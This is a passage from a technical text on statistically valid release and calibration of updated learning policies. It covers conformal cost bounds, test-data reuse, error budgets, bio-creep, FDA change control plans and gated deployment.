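Suppose the team releases a version only if its 90% bound is at most 1. The candidate takes the fast route on 40% of trips, so 12% of its trips end in a breakdown, and a bound of 1 or less can hold on at most 88% of them. With 99 calibration trips, the candidate passes if at most nine broke down, which happens with about 24% of calibration sets. The other 76% give a bound of 10, which always holds, so average coverage over all sets is about 97%. But the team releases the candidate only when the bound is at most 1, and the bounds from those sets hold on only about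 86% of trips. If the team collects a new set after each refusal, the candidate has a 74% chance of passing within five attempts.

The remedy is to use one set of episodes to decide whether to release a version and another to compute the bound. The bound then has at least 90% coverage on average for every version that passes.

### Reusing one test set

Reusing test data is most tempting for models that only predict, because the same labelled cases can test every version. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was worse. The developer learned only whether each update had passed, and kept changing the model in the same direction as updates that had passed.

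Testing each update separately at the 10% level approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. The final model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, had fallen by 0.025 on average, although it appeared to have risen by at least 0.02.

A valid correction has to cover every update the developer might have proposed after any sequence of passes and failures. With 15 updates, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing a 10% error probability equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, so only updates with large improvements pass.

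The paper recovers some of this lost power by recycling. When an update passes, its share of the error probability moves to later tests. The probability of making at least one bad approval stays within the limit because a correct approval uses none of the allowed error, and after a wrong one, a bad approval has already occurred. Another method asks the developer to register an update procedure in advance, and gains power when the real updates resemble the registered ones. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly helpful updates, dividing the error probability equally approved 2 updates on average, recycling approved 4.5, and the registered procedure approved 5.5. The registered procedure suits a learning policy well because the policy's update rule can be written down before the data arrive.

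### An error budget for an unlimited series

If each version's bound misses on at most 10% of episodes on average, and every version serves for equally long, the whole series also misses on at most 10% of episodes on average. This guarantee doesn't require splitting an error budget across versions.

If the team promises that every version's bound really covers 90% of episodes, it needs to budget the risk of a bad calibration set, because that risk adds up over releases. The team can allow a total risk of 5% and give release j a fraction 1/(j(j + 1)) of it, the same split used for the starting capital of the restarted bets.

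The simplest bound is the largest calibration cost. It covers less than 90% of episodes only if all n calibration costs fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has probability at most 0.9ⁿ.

| Release | Allowed error | Episodes for 90% coverage | Episodes for 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 36 | about 3,700 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 74 | about 7,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 116 | about 12,200 |
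| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 160 | about 16,800 |

The requirement grows only logarithmically, so calibration can continue indefinitely.

Approval tests are harder to sustain. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that an error budget that must last forever eventually leaves too little power to approve good updates. They instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so the share of the budget used by a test becomes available again once that test leaves the window. With a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 proposals, each test can use an error level of a little over 1% indefinitely, but the series may contain about one bad approval for every 75 proposals.

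### One update schedule

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day and each new version runs on all of them. The table shows what share of a version's trips goes to calibration.

| Time between updates | 99 episodes | 999 episodes | 2,995 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3% | 3% | 10% |
| 7 days | 1.4% | 14% | 43% |
| 2 days | 5% | 50% | impossible |
| 1 day | 10% | 99.9% | impossible |

If each version is calibrated on 999 episodes, calibration takes up more than half of the trips when the team updates more often than every 2 days. With 2,995 episodes the threshold is every 6 days, and with 99 it is about every 5 hours. The calibration trips still serve as training data, but a version has no bound of its own until they have been collected.

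### Calibrating without exposing people

Calibration episodes expose people to a version that nobody has approved yet. If the candidate version takes the fast route on 80% of trips, 999 calibration trips produce about 240 breakdowns, compared with 30 under the old policy.

In shadow running, the candidate receives real contexts and picks actions, but only the old version's actions are carried out. This is enough for a model that only predicts, as long as its predictions do not affect the outcomes, because the team can score every prediction. With a policy, the team can use only the trips on which both versions pick the same action, and too few of those are fast. A 90% bound from these trips would be about 0.99 and hold on only 75% of the candidate's trips.

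Reweighting corrects this mismatch. Wan and colleagues' selection step keeps one old trip in eight for this candidate, so collecting 999 trips requires about 8,000 old ones, or eight days of normal service. If an update at most doubles the probability of any action, it keeps one trip in two. The conditions given earlier still apply, so the team must train the candidate on other episodes.

A small rollout provides actual cost data, even for actions missing from the old log. If the candidate runs on 5% of trips, it makes 50 a day, so 999 calibration trips take 20 days. This spreads the trips over time but exposes just as many of them to the candidate.

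A small rollout can also hide effects that appear only at scale. In the earlier example of a road that wears down with use, suppose 30% of a candidate policy's trips are fast. Running it on 5% of the fleet raises the overall share of fast trips only to 11%, so a 90% bound calibrated on its trips accounts for almost none of the extra wear that full release would cause, and would then hold on only 87% of trips. The team should therefore widen the rollout in stages and recalibrate at each one.

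### Gated deployment

A team can check whether a candidate policy is better than the running one before exposing anyone to it. Karampatziakis and colleagues do this with a method they call gated deployment. The candidate stays in a staging area while the running policy collects data. The team tracks the candidate's average reward minus the running policy's with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the team looks. It deploys the candidate once the whole interval is above zero and discards it once the whole interval is below zero.

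With costs instead of rewards, each old trip contributes its policy ratio times its cost, minus its cost. For the candidate with 80% fast trips, a breakdown contributes 8 × 10 − 10 = 70, and a cautious trip contributes −0.78 times its cost. The average is about 2.0, the true rise in cost from 0.785 to 2.78. The team would eventually discard this candidate without running it.

With the extension by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the running policy may keep learning in the meantime.

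The gate compares averages, so a version that passes still needs calibration before it has a cost bound. Each gate also needs a share of the error budget. If the shares add up to 5% and only proven improvements pass, then with 95% probability every release in the series was an improvement when the team approved it.

### Decline through repeated approvals

Many approval rules accept a new version if it is not much worse than the last one. Suppose the vehicle's team accepts any update that raises the average cost by at most 0.1. Ten such updates could raise it from 0.785 to 1.785, even though each one passed. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. It can arise when trials compare each new drug with the latest approved one.

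Feng and colleagues simulated updates to a diagnostic test, measured by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 points. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched places with each proposal. In the second, proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. In the third, the developer retrained one model on growing data.

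| Approval rule | First simulation, final sensitivity | Second simulation, final sensitivity | Third simulation, average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
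| Approve everything | falls to chance level | 0.711 | 0.922 |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed a steady decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented this, but allowed a worse version to replace a good later one as long as it still beat the original. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems, but was somewhat slower when the updates were good.

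### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a rule of this kind to medical devices that use AI. Under its current recommendations, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits a plan describing its intended updates, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new submission for each one.

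Under the previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan must set acceptance criteria in advance, and test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. A manufacturer that departs from its plan, for example by releasing an update that failed its criteria, risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

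The 2024 text also guards against gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version from before the plan's changes. An updated version can become the reference only after a new review. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that experts review the device every couple of years and that an automatic rule approve updates in between.

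Other regulators are moving in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published in August, calls for quantitative and statistically sound criteria and a mechanism that keeps failed updates from being released. It also allows software to apply changes automatically and to adapt differently at each hospital. Local adaptation multiplies the number of calibration cases needed. If 50 hospitals each have their own version, 999 cases per version add up to about 50,000. The same month, FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

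These plans cover whether an update meets its performance criteria. A manufacturer that also wants a bound for individual cases has to add the calibration step itself.

### The case for continuous updating

In the third simulation in the table, where updates were good, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the rule with an error budget. Both ended at about 0.95, so approving everything helped by reaching a good model sooner.

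When the environment is changing, a long calibration also includes data from conditions that no longer hold. Suppose breakdowns start at 4% of a version's trips and rise by 0.2 points a day. Calibrating on 999 trips takes 20 days at a 5% rollout and gives a 90% bound of about 0.96, which covers 88% of trips at release and 84% after 20 days of use. Calibrating on 99 trips takes two days and gives a bound of about 0.94. If the team replaces that bound after four days, its average coverage never falls below 89%. The smaller set makes the bound's coverage vary by 3 points instead of 1, but in this example the longer calibration loses more coverage to the rising breakdown rate.

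Approval tests can fail for the same reason. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, their rule with an error budget approved updates that were better only at certain times. Its final sensitivity was 0.63, compared with 0.77 without any updates. They recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably constant before using such a rule. The simulation did not include a learner without an approval rule, so it does not show that continuous updating would have done better.

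Freezing delays improvements and new routes, but it does not prevent a fast response to danger. The team can return to the cautious route without new calibration because it has already accepted that route's risk.

A compromise is to keep each version frozen until a test finds evidence that the data have changed. Vovk and colleagues split the training data into three parts, use each part in turn as calibration data for a model trained on the other two, and run a conformal test martingale for each model. If the team retrains when any of the three martingales exceeds 100, the probability of ever retraining because of a false alarm is at most 3%.

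A team can also protect a frozen version's bound against changes it has not yet detected by running adaptive conformal inference alongside it and using the higher of the two bounds for each episode. An episode then misses only if its cost exceeds both. While the environment is stable, next-episode coverage is at least that of the frozen bound. If the environment changes, the long-run miss rate still cannot exceed the limit that adaptive conformal inference guarantees. However, the combined bound is often higher than necessary and sometimes infinite.
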